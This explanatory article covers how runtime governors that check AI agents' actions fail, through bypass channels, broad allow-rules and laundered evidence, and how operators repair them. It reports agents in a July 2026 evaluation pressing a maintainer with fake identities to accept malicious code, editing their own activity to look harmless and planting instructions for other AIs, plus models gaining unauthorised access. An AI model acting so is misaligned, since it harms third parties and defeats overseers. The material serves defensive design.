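# How governors that monitor AI agents fail: bypass channels, evidence laundering, rubber-stamping and backlog starvation

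## What is a runtime governor, and what does it have to get right?

A runtime governor checks each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or passes the decision to someone else. The need for such checks arose when companies let language models run commands, edit files, issue refunds and send messages. These actions change things directly, without a reader first deciding what to do with the model's text, and some of the changes are permanent.

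An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. Its language model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it goes along, so the same agent may take a different route through the same task each time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls such a route an execution path and reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A tool is any function or service the agent can use, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. A tool call is a request to use a tool. It names the tool and supplies arguments (Shaw, 2026, *One Policy, Four Interception Points*). For a search, the arguments are the text to look for and the number of results to return. Some calls also have a target, such as a web address or a file path.

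A governor decides at run time whether a call may proceed. It can be a rule engine, a classifier model, a person or some combination. Instructions in the agent's prompt are not a governor. Kaptein and colleagues point out that telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to do so, but nothing stops the email if the agent sends it anyway. Ordinary access control can stop the email by denying the agent permission to send any, but it doesn't consider the agent's earlier actions. An agent's job may include both reading a customer database and emailing outside addresses, yet doing the first and then the second can leak data. Fatmi (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Faramesh*, arguing that identity systems determine who may act, but not whether a particular action should go ahead now.

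### One action, from proposal to effect

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes an incident with the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a line of work on a piece of software that developers keep apart from the main version until it is ready. Copies can exist on a developer's own machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

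Suppose the pattern matches forty branches and a governor can block the command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies seven points in an agent's work where a check can step in, and the deletion passes through all of them. The agent forms a plan, retrieves the list of branches, selects the command line as its tool and writes the arguments. It then sends the command to the server, which is the commit. The server's reply goes back to the agent, and the system seals a record of what happened. Until the commit, the governor can prevent the deletion by refusing the command. Afterward, someone has to restore forty branches, which is possible only if copies still exist.

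Most governors in use check calls at the commit, because that is where the agent's software passes them to the outside world. Tallam considers a check at the planning stage more powerful, since it could cover the whole sequence before any of it runs, but few agent systems offer a place to attach one.

At the commit, a decision point evaluates the proposed action and an enforcement point carries out its answer. In Oathpost, the governance software that Shaw built and tested, the decision point receives the caller's identity and role, the tool, the arguments, the target and some counts of recent calls. It evaluates every rule for that role, writes a record and returns an answer. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual draft for the internet's main standards body, takes this division from an older protocol for network policy. The division matters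 because a denial has no effect unless the enforcement point carries it out. In Oathpost's "observe" mode, which is for trying out new rules, the action proceeds even if the decision point answers "deny". In Fatmi's prototype, by contrast, the component that executes actions rejects any request without a signed permit from the governor for that exact action.

### Rules, classifiers and people

The simplest governor is a set of fixed rules. Oathpost's rules cover who is calling, which tools each role may use, what values the arguments may take, where the call may go, how often the caller may make it and on whose behalf. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software framework for running agents that sorts each proposed call into allow, deny or prompt, which means asking a person. Rules give the same result for the same input every time, and an auditor can replay them. They are poorly suited to judging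 intent. For example, a rule can forbid deletions on the shared server, but it cannot determine whether an instruction to "clean up" was meant to include them.

A classifier model can attempt that judgement. It is a second AI model that compares the proposed action with the user's request and estimates whether the user authorised it. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and in August 2026 Anthropic made that mode the default for everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans who had not chosen otherwise (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The classifier's estimates can be wrong, so it will sometimes allow a dangerous action and sometimes block a harmless one.

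A human approver may know things that a rule or model lacks, such as that a colleague is on leave and left unfinished work in one of the forty branches. Kaptein and colleagues value this judgement highly, but they object to treating human approval as a governance system on its own. Something else must first decide which actions to send to the person and what information to include. In practice, operators combine the three kinds, with rules handling the routine calls, a classifier handling the doubtful ones and a person deciding the rest.

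A governor, whether human or automated, often needs more options than "yes" and "no". Tallam proposes six further responses, and *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses seven in all. The two sets overlap, and the table applies the main responses to the branches.

| Answer | Effect | For the forty branches |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs as proposed | The server deletes all forty |
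| Deny | The action does not run | The branches stay, and the agent receives a refusal |
| Modify | The governor rewrites the action first | The command now covers only the user's local copies |
| Ask for evidence | The action waits for specific missing facts | The agent must show that the main version already contains each branch's work |
| Escalate | A person or a stricter check decides | The user reads the forty names and chooses |
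| Pause | The action waits for a condition to clear | Deletion waits until the team has finished a release |
| Roll back | The system undoes an effect that has already occurred | A script restores the branches from a backup |

Bhadane and colleagues treat rolling back separately from the other answers, because undoing an effect is a different operation from refusing a proposal, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Their system is therefore stricter about irreversible actions. A doubt about a reversible action may lead only to closer monitoring, while the same doubt about an irreversible one sends it to a person.

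### Why an agent proposes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons. The agent may be overeager, working towards the user's goal but going further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it came across. It may misjudge how far an action reaches and treat a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow injected instructions, which an attacker has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last case in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

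Any of these agents could delete forty branches, and the governor would receive the same command each time. An overeager agent deletes them because they look untidy, a mistaken one because it takes a colleague's branches for the user's, a hijacked one because someone slipped an instruction into a project file, and a misaligned one to remove the record of its own earlier changes.

A governor therefore has to handle all four causes, and remedies for one don't address the others. A filter for planted instructions does nothing about honest mistakes, and a clearer prompt may restrain an overeager agent but not a hijacked one. Asking the agent to justify itself helps only if the agent is well informed and candid, because a mistaken agent will sincerely give a wrong answer and a hijacked one may give whatever answer gets the action through. Blocking the command works regardless of why the agent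 issued it. Tallam argues similarly that, for injected instructions, the governor should stop the effect the attacker wants instead of trying to recognise the attacker's text.

The cause still affects how much anyone knows about a governor's performance. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those are the cases it has real examples of. Operators have less evidence of how well a governor handles the other two causes.

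### What computer security already required

Giving powerful, possibly untrustworthy users access to a shared system was a problem long before AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on what this would take. The concern was more about users who had legitimate access and could run any program than about outsiders breaking in. An agent with valid credentials and a command line is in a similar position to those users.

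The report's central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, and if the operators suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three. It switched off its memory checks while it was doing work on a user's behalf. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too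 large to analyze and test completely. As evidence that it was not tamper-proof, Anderson cited a number of successful penetration exercises against it.

Governors for agents meet these requirements unevenly. A compact rule engine can meet all three if it runs outside the agent's reach and every action has to pass through it. Checks inside the agent's own code are weaker because, as Kaptein and colleagues note, an agent that can write programs can in principle write one that bypasses them. A classifier model fails the third requirement however well it performs, because nobody can completely analyse a large neural network. Nobody can completely analyse a human approver either. Operators know about both only through testing, and Anderson argued that when a team of testers finds no flaw, the system's security is still unknown.

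*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also treats remembered permissions as suspect, because the authority behind them may have changed by the time someone uses them. Another, least privilege, gives each program and user only the permissions the job needs. If an agent's credentials cover only the user's own machine, it cannot delete anything on the server, even if the governor makes a mistake.

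Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any action that is not explicitly permitted. A gap in a list of permitted actions stops legitimate work, so somebody complains and the error comes to light, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets a dangerous action through, possibly without anyone noticing. Current software does not always follow this principle. Oathpost, by default, lets a call proceed and raises an alert when its decision point is unavailable. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so this choice is not automatically wrong, but it needs a reason.

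### What a governor cannot do

A governor can meet all of these requirements and still enforce a bad policy, because they concern only the check. Bhadane and colleagues say that their system cannot enforce a rule that nobody has written into it. It can confirm that the required evidence is present, that the source is on record and that a claim agrees with the recorded facts, but it cannot determine whether a well-supported professional judgement is right. Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of the agent's intentions out of scope, because judging them would make the system unpredictable.

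Suppose a company's policy lets its maintenance agent delete any branch that nobody has touched for ninety days, and one such branch holds the only copy of code a customer still runs. A governor working exactly as designed will let the agent delete that branch, because the policy permits it.

### Four conditions, four failures

Even with the right policy, four things have to go well before it can stop a bad action.

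The action has to reach the governor before it takes effect. Engineers use "coverage" to mean the share of consequential actions that do so, and a "bypass channel" is any route around the governor. If the governor checks only the command line, but the agent can also delete branches through the server's web interface, the rule against deletions does little to prevent them. Zagarella's draft makes the general point that a stage gives no assurance if an action can skip it, however finely that stage grades risk.

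The governor also needs accurate information. Suppose a rule allows an agent to delete branches that have been merged, meaning their work is already in the main version. The rule depends on someone checking that the branches were merged. The agent may have only guessed this from their names, a second agent may have repeated the guess in a summary, and the approver may then read it as an established fact. This is called evidence laundering, where a claim seems better supported than it is because it has passed through several steps, even though none of them verified it.

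Then the governor has to exercise judgement. An approver who clicks "yes" on all forty names without reading them has recorded a review without doing one. This is called rubber-stamping, and software can do it too, for instance when an operator sets a rule so broad that it permits every command.

The last condition is that decisions arrive in time. Agents propose actions faster than people can review them, so requests form a backlog. A request may starve, meaning it waits indefinitely because others always go first or because the reviewers have no capacity left. The system can be set to fail open, which lets the action proceed without a decision, or to fail closed, which holds the action and stops the work.

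Strength on one condition cannot make up for weakness on another. Suppose 95 per cent of dangerous actions reach the governor, 95 per cent of those arrive with a true description, and the governor judges 95 per cent of those correctly and makes 95 per cent of those correct decisions in time. All four conditions then hold for about 81 per cent of dangerous actions. A classifier that never made an error would raise that figure only to about 86 per cent.

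Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. When an operator closes a bypass channel, the actions that used it enter the queue instead. A longer queue either delays decisions or forces approvers to make them faster, and an approver with twice as many requests to review in an afternoon will probably read each one less carefully.

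## How do actions reach the world without passing the governor?

An agent usually bypasses a governor through a route that existed before the agent arrived or that someone opened to get work done, so it seldom needs to break in. It takes the route because it leads to the goal.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and a governor checks every call to the refund tool. The shop's engineers can also edit the order database directly to fix corrupt records. The warehouse still runs an older program that issues refunds on its own. A business the shop bought last year takes payments through a second provider. All three routes can return money to a customer, and the governor checks none of them.

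### Routes that nobody registered

Bhadane and colleagues call this governance bypass and give similar examples: a database edit, a payment system or a manual override outside the governor's reach. Their governor uses a manifest, which lists the operations that change a record or commit the company to something. An engineer maintains the list, and the agent cannot alter it. Any operation missing from it goes ahead unchecked, so the list has to be complete on the first day and stay complete as the company adds software. They also estimate when each kind of failure comes to light, for instance at an audit or when a customer makes an insurance claim, and their estimate for governance bypass is "never".

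An unregistered route matters only if the agent can reach it. An agent whose only tool is a refund form cannot touch the database, but one with a command line can reach whatever its machine and passwords allow. Kaptein and colleagues note that such an agent could call a service directly from a program it has written, start a second process or change the environment it runs in. They therefore assume, rather than prove, that the operator built the system to intercept every action, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

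Actions may also bypass the governor through a helper. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a "shadow delegate", a tool or process that an authorised agent brings in without the user's permission. The helper has no more authority than the agent that called it, but only the authorised agent appears in the log, so a reviewer can't tell from it that anything else took part.

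### Rules that name an action

Even a registered action can escape a rule, because most rules name a tool or a command, while the operator cares about the effect, and different tools or commands can often produce the same effect. For example, a company may forbid its agent to email outside addresses but place no limits on its calendar. The agent can then send text to an outsider in the title or description of a calendar invitation. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns of a simpler failure, in which a developer registers a tool under an unexpected name and a rule that lists the usual name no longer applies to it.

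An agent can find a route that a rule doesn't cover without trying to evade the rule. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A rule about the internal drive would not have applied to that site, but the classifier in auto mode refused the action and asked the user what to do next.

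A rule can also fail because the governor checks calls at a point where the facts it needs are missing. Shaw's Oathpost can check calls in a library inside the agent's own program, at the connection between the agent and its tools, in outgoing network traffic, or at a hook where a coding agent submits each call for checking. Shaw ran the same policy at all four points. Of ten test cases for rules about who was calling, the library evaluated all ten, the hook two, and the other two points one each. Of 266 cases for rules about a call's arguments, the hook evaluated 261 and the other three points evaluated all of them. An operator who moved the check from the library to the network would therefore lose most of the rules about who was calling, even though every call still passed through the governor.

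### Permission rules that cover almost anything

Users open some channels themselves. In Claude Code, a developer can write an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written one as of June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. A developer might write such a rule so that the agent can run tests without asking. But Python can also delete files, contact servers and start other programs, so the rule lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

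Anthropic does not say whether the last two percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, about 97 per cent of the rule-writers had given up nearly all control over shell commands. If they refer only to rule-writers, about half of them had, or roughly 24 per cent of active users. The company puts the growth at about five percentage points every five weeks.

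Many users turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The figures don't measure how often this caused harm. A developer who runs the agent on a disposable machine risks little by turning off the prompts, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions ran on such machines. It also published the figures to argue for auto mode, which replaces the prompts. Still, an operator cannot assume that a person approved every shell command run in the company.

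Sometimes an agent has broad permission that nobody chose. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action when no policy is loaded, and also in a permissive mode meant for development, which a team may leave on by mistake. A team can also import the toolkit into its program, never configure it, and believe that its agent is under control. Outside testers from the company Periculo found these gaps. Microsoft advises operators to run the toolkit in strict mode, which refuses anything that no rule permits, and to use its diagnostic commands to confirm that enforcement is on.

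### Why friction produces bypass

Permission prompts take up users' time, and users can usually get rid of them. Anthropic estimates that these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Suppose a developer receives 100 prompts a day, spends 20 seconds on each, and one in 5,000 involves a dangerous command. The developer would spend 33 minutes a day on prompts and see a dangerous command about once every fifty working days, after some 28 hours of checking.

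The developer spends those 28 hours, while the harm may fall on someone else, such as the colleague whose branch disappears. The developer can avoid all 28 hours by adding one broad rule, which takes a few seconds. Bucci and colleagues call granting broad authority to stop the interruptions a rational response, and they blame systems that check every action alike, whatever its consequences. They propose basing the strictness of each check on what the action could do. Some evidence from practice comes from Anthropic, which says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

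Outright bans can have the same result as too many prompts. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a system that forbids an agent from delegating part of its authority to a helper. The work still needs doing, so people share whole credentials instead, which gives the helper more power than a permissive rule would have. An operator who tightens a control should therefore check how people respond over the following week.

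### An open network: the July 2026 incident

An unrestricted internet connection is the widest channel because it lets the agent act through any public online service. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this during a routine evaluation, which its *Incident Report* (2026) describes in detail.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skill. Each agent worked alone over many steps to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other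 systems, but nothing blocked the agents from reaching systems outside the institute.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine out of 43.

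Most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, the volunteers who review proposed changes, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to people and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

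The human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

The institute had no monitoring built for the evaluation. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

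AISI lists several causes, including the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt is only a partial explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed that instruction. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

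The institute cautions that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions partly created by its own choices, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The public cannot obtain the models in that configuration. The agents did not break out of their test environment, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. In August it was also unclear how far the agent had believed its targets were part of a fictional scenario.

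For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran simulated copies of the evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

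The missing check matters more for governor design than the agent's beliefs. The institute had guarded the boundary between the agents and its own systems, and that boundary held. But it had no control that could refuse an action on the public internet, so the first party able to refuse the malicious code was a maintainer who had no part in the test. AISI (2026) itself concluded in October that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

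An operator can also have an open network without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the live internet. Anyone relying on that description would have seen no need for a governor on outgoing traffic.

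### Keeping the keys out of the agent's hands

The most effective repair is to remove the agent's ability to act directly. Bhadane and colleagues give the execution credentials (the passwords and keys that outside services require) to a connector, a separate component that calls those services on the agent's behalf. In the shop, the agent proposes a £60 refund and the connector passes the proposal to the governor. If the governor allows it, the connector confirms just before the call that the permission is still valid, then uses its key to instruct the payment provider. If the agent writes its own program to contact the provider, the provider rejects the request because the program has no key. Bhadane and colleagues write that interception then depends on "credential topology, not convention", meaning that it works because of where the credentials are held, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

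To move the keys, the operator has to find and cancel every old copy in scripts and settings files, since one forgotten key keeps the old route open. Each service needs a connector, and because the connector now holds all the keys, it needs strong protection. Bhadane and colleagues also require older programs and background jobs either to call the governor or to be openly declared outside its guarantee. When a connector retries a failed call, it goes back to the governor with an identifier for the original request, which helps prevent a refund from being issued twice.

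This repair does not help where an agent can obtain its own credentials. In the July incident, the agent acted through accounts it had created.

### Approving an effect instead of a name

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Tallam uses capabilities as permissions for agents. The approver grants something like "send text to this outside address until five o'clock", and any tool that would have that effect needs the grant. The email tool and the calendar tool then need the same permission, so an agent can't get around a missing grant by switching between them.

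Capabilities also limit what an agent can do on another's behalf. In Tallam's design, it has only the permissions that every agent in the delegation chain holds. If a planning agent may write only to colleagues and hands a task to an agent that may write to anyone, the second agent may write only to colleagues while it works on that task. Because each agent can pass on a narrower permission than its own, delegation doesn't require sharing a whole credential.

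Labelling is difficult because someone must work out every effect each tool can have. Overlooking the calendar's description field, for example, recreates the original gap. Refusing unlabelled tools by default limits the damage, so Microsoft recommends strict mode to guard against tools with unexpected names. For the same reason, it recommends rules that match name patterns over rules that list exact names. Some effects also depend on the destination. Anthropic explains that auto mode checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted place before the upload runs, because the same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another.

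### Limiting outgoing traffic

A network limit works even when the agent has found a tool nobody thought of, because the traffic still has to leave the machine. The operator lists the destinations the task needs and blocks the rest. After the July incident, AISI began building such controls into its cyber ranges. It had already used them in all its other evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had put tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring in place and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

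However, a list of allowed destinations doesn't control what the agent does at each one. An agent can download tools from a code-sharing site or submit malicious code to it, and a list that includes the site permits both. The operator needs a rule that allows reading and blocks posting, or an internal copy of the tools so that the agent has no reason to visit the site.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes a stricter approach. The company moved the training and evaluation of its most advanced models into offline environments and had its strongest models test the boundary. Those models still found new paths to the internet, which supports testing any network limit before relying on it. Offline environments suit research better than daily business, since an agent that issues refunds has to reach a payment provider.

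### Broad rules and emergency access

In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before its classifier, so a rule that allowed all Python commands would let them skip the classifier. Claude Code therefore sets aside any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code and keeps the narrower ones. It does not edit the user's settings file. If an operator deleted the broad rules instead, users would probably write them again. Users lose little when the rules are set aside, because the classifier prevents most permission prompts anyway.

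The protection ends when the user leaves auto mode. The broad rules then apply again, and the mode without checks is still available. Company administrators can make auto mode the default for everyone. Anthropic has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

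Engineers need a way around the governor in emergencies. If the governor fails while the shop is charging customers twice, an engineer must be able to issue refunds at once. Bhadane and colleagues allow emergency "break-glass" access, provided the system logs every use. A useful log entry records who used the access, why and for how long, and someone else reads it the next day. If engineers use this access every afternoon, the ordinary route is probably too slow for the work, which the operator won't fix by issuing a sterner warning.

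### Reconciling effects with decisions

All these repairs depend on the operator knowing the routes. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* proposes a score for how completely a design covers them:

Coverage(F, C) = (1/|F|) × Σ mapped(fᵢ)

Here F is the list of items to control, and mapped(fᵢ) is 1 if item i has at least one path for enforcement, monitoring or audit, and 0 otherwise. With nine of ten items mapped, the score is 0.9. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) cautions that the score is not proof of security, and that only testing at run time can show whether a control fires. The formula also counts an item with only an audit log as much as one with a block, and a route missing from F, such as the shop's second payment provider, does not lower the score.

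Reconciliation can find a route that bypasses the governor because it starts from the effects of actions. The operator takes an independent record of what happened and checks each entry for a matching decision by the governor. Accountants do the same when they compare a company's books with its bank statement.

Suppose that on one day the shop's governor allowed 940 refunds. The main payment provider's statement shows 948, and the emergency access log shows eight. The totals agree, so a hurried reviewer would stop there. Matching each refund to its own decision reveals discrepancies that don't appear in the totals, and more emerge when the finance team adds the second provider's statement.

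| Refunds that took place | Number | Decision on record |
|---|---|---|
| Main provider, matched to an allowance | 931 | Yes |
| Main provider, emergency access | 8 | No, but the log names the engineer |
| Main provider, paid twice after a retry | 5 | Only for the first payment |
| Main provider, unexplained | 4 | No |
| Second provider | 37 | No |
| Total | 985 | 931 |

Nine of the 940 allowed refunds never took place, perhaps because the calls failed. Nine other refunds, the five duplicates and the four unexplained ones, took place without a decision, so the totals still matched.

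The governor decided on 931 of the 985 refunds, or 94.5 per cent. If refunds through the main provider average £30 and those through the second average £400, it decided on £27,930 of the £43,240 paid out, which is under 65 per cent. The second provider handled fewer than 4 per cent of the refunds but about a third of the money. An operator who had to choose would therefore connect that provider to the governor first, then trace the four unexplained refunds, and finally repair the retries.

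The record of effects has to come from a source the agent cannot write to. During the July incident the agent edited its own earlier activity, so an operator who used that activity as the record would have been comparing the log with the agent's edited version of events. Reconciliation also happens too late to stop an action. Kaptein and colleagues rank checks that run after execution below checks that run before it, and treat them as a fallback where interception is not available. A daily comparison would have exposed the shop's second provider within a day, but up to a day's refunds would already have been paid.

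### What the governor never sees

Bhadane and colleagues exclude governance bypass from their system's guarantee, which covers only registered operations. They write that "no layer can intervene on what it never sees." They tested the design by replaying 42 scripted cases, two of which included attempts to get around the controls. In one, an agent asked again for an action that the governor had denied, and in the other, an agent contradicted a fact that ruled out its action. The governor refused both requests, but both had been submitted to it, so the replay provides no evidence about actions that bypass the governor.

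Reconciliation eases this limit but doesn't remove it, because it also needs a record to compare against. The shop found its 37 refunds because the finance team had a statement from the second provider, but no such statement would show a leaked customer list.

Anthropic met the same problem when it looked for incidents like the ones caused by its misconfigured tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent that picked out those transcripts had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged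 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

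## How can an unverified claim come to look verified?

When an action reaches the governor, it comes with claims, for example that the user asked for it, that a branch is already merged, or that a manager agreed to a refund. The governor can seldom check these claims directly, so it relies on text that other programs and models have already handled. Any of those programs or models can launder the evidence by making a claim look better supported without checking it.

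*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) proposes that a step adds real support to a claim only if it brings in a new observation or applies a rule of inference that someone has independently shown to be correct. Passing the claim through another program does neither. Yet agent software commonly treats whatever a tool returns as an observation, even when the tool is a second language model. If an agent asks such a tool, labeled a "risk expert", whether deleting forty branches is safe, it receives the model's opinion in the same form as a reading from the server.

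Romanchuk and Bondar therefore sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as database queries and sensors, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform those reports by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which the software should never record as observations. The argument is theoretical, and its standard is stricter than statistics requires, since the opinion of a model that is usually right is some evidence. But a governor can weigh that opinion properly only if it can distinguish the opinion from an observation.

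### How a warning disappears

Most evidence laundering doesn't require an attacker. Agents write long notes, and shortening them means leaving something out. Suppose a planning agent writes that, according to an unverified message, the team lead has approved deleting the branches. This might be summarized as "The team lead has approved deleting the branches," which keeps everything that seems to matter for the task but omits that the message was unverified.

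Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what this does to a governor's decisions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as issuing a $480 refund or giving a contractor access to a dashboard, that a governor should refuse or escalate unless they have real authorisation. Another 16 actions were safe and routine, such as adding a new colleague to a shared calendar. Eleven language models acted as the governor. Nine were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Hu could use the other two only through an online service.

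Each model judged each action under four conditions. In the first, the note attached to the action made no claim about authorisation. In the other three, the note contained the same sentence, "this action is authorized". It either introduced the sentence as an unverified assertion by the planning agent, gave it no introduction, or labelled it "VERIFIED". The table shows average approval of the 40 risky actions for six of the eleven models.

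| Model | No claim | Marked unverified | Marker lost | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the marker disappeared, approval of risky actions rose from 5 to 60 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9 to 98 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. These rates were about the same as when the authorisation carried a "VERIFIED" label.

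Six of the eleven models approved most of the risky actions even with the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 per cent when the note made no claim about authorisation and 99 per cent when it contained a claim marked as unverified. The model evidently responded to the claim regardless of the warning, so preserving the warning does not help with a governor like that.

Hu also used two published collections of harmful or unsafe requests. Adding a note that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised, without stating whether anyone had checked, raised average approval from 15.6 to 29.8 per cent in one collection and from 53.0 to 73.5 per cent in the other.

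To measure how often ordinary software drops the warning that a claim is unverified, Hu collected 60 summaries and 250 shortened notes like those an agent keeps in long-term memory. Two stronger models judged whether each text still conveyed that nobody had verified the claim. Between 10 and 13 per cent of summaries dropped the warning, or 17 per cent including those that only weakened it. Memory notes dropped it in 36 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the warning from none of its 12 summaries but from 90 per cent of its memory notes, so an operator who tested only its summaries would have missed the problem.

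Hu then ran the steps in sequence. A claim marked as unverified passed through a summariser and a memory compressor before one of three models decided on the action. These models had approved between 0 and 5 per cent of the risky actions when the marker was intact, but they approved between 57 and 81 per cent at the end of the pipeline.

Keeping the "unverified" marker also made the three models more likely to refuse actions of every kind, including those that needed no special authorisation. They refused 47, 57 and 100 per cent of the safe actions with the marker in place, and none after the pipeline.

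A more careful summariser helped only a little. Hu switched to one that kept the wording of the warning 98 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent, but the two models tested still approved 43 and 48 per cent of risky actions. The new summaries often stated the authorisation first and added at the end that verification was not available, so the warning no longer clearly applied to the claim.

Telling the governor to refuse anything unverified removed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The instruction also made Llama-3.1-8B reject many safe actions whose authorisation carried the "VERIFIED" label.

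These percentages are not reliable estimates of the rates for current products. Most of the models were small: the open-weight ones in the main experiment had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Neither online model was among the strongest of 2026. Stronger models may heed a warning more reliably, but even an excellent governor cannot read a warning that is no longer there. Its only defence then is to treat every bare claim of authorisation as unverified.

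### A story in place of the facts

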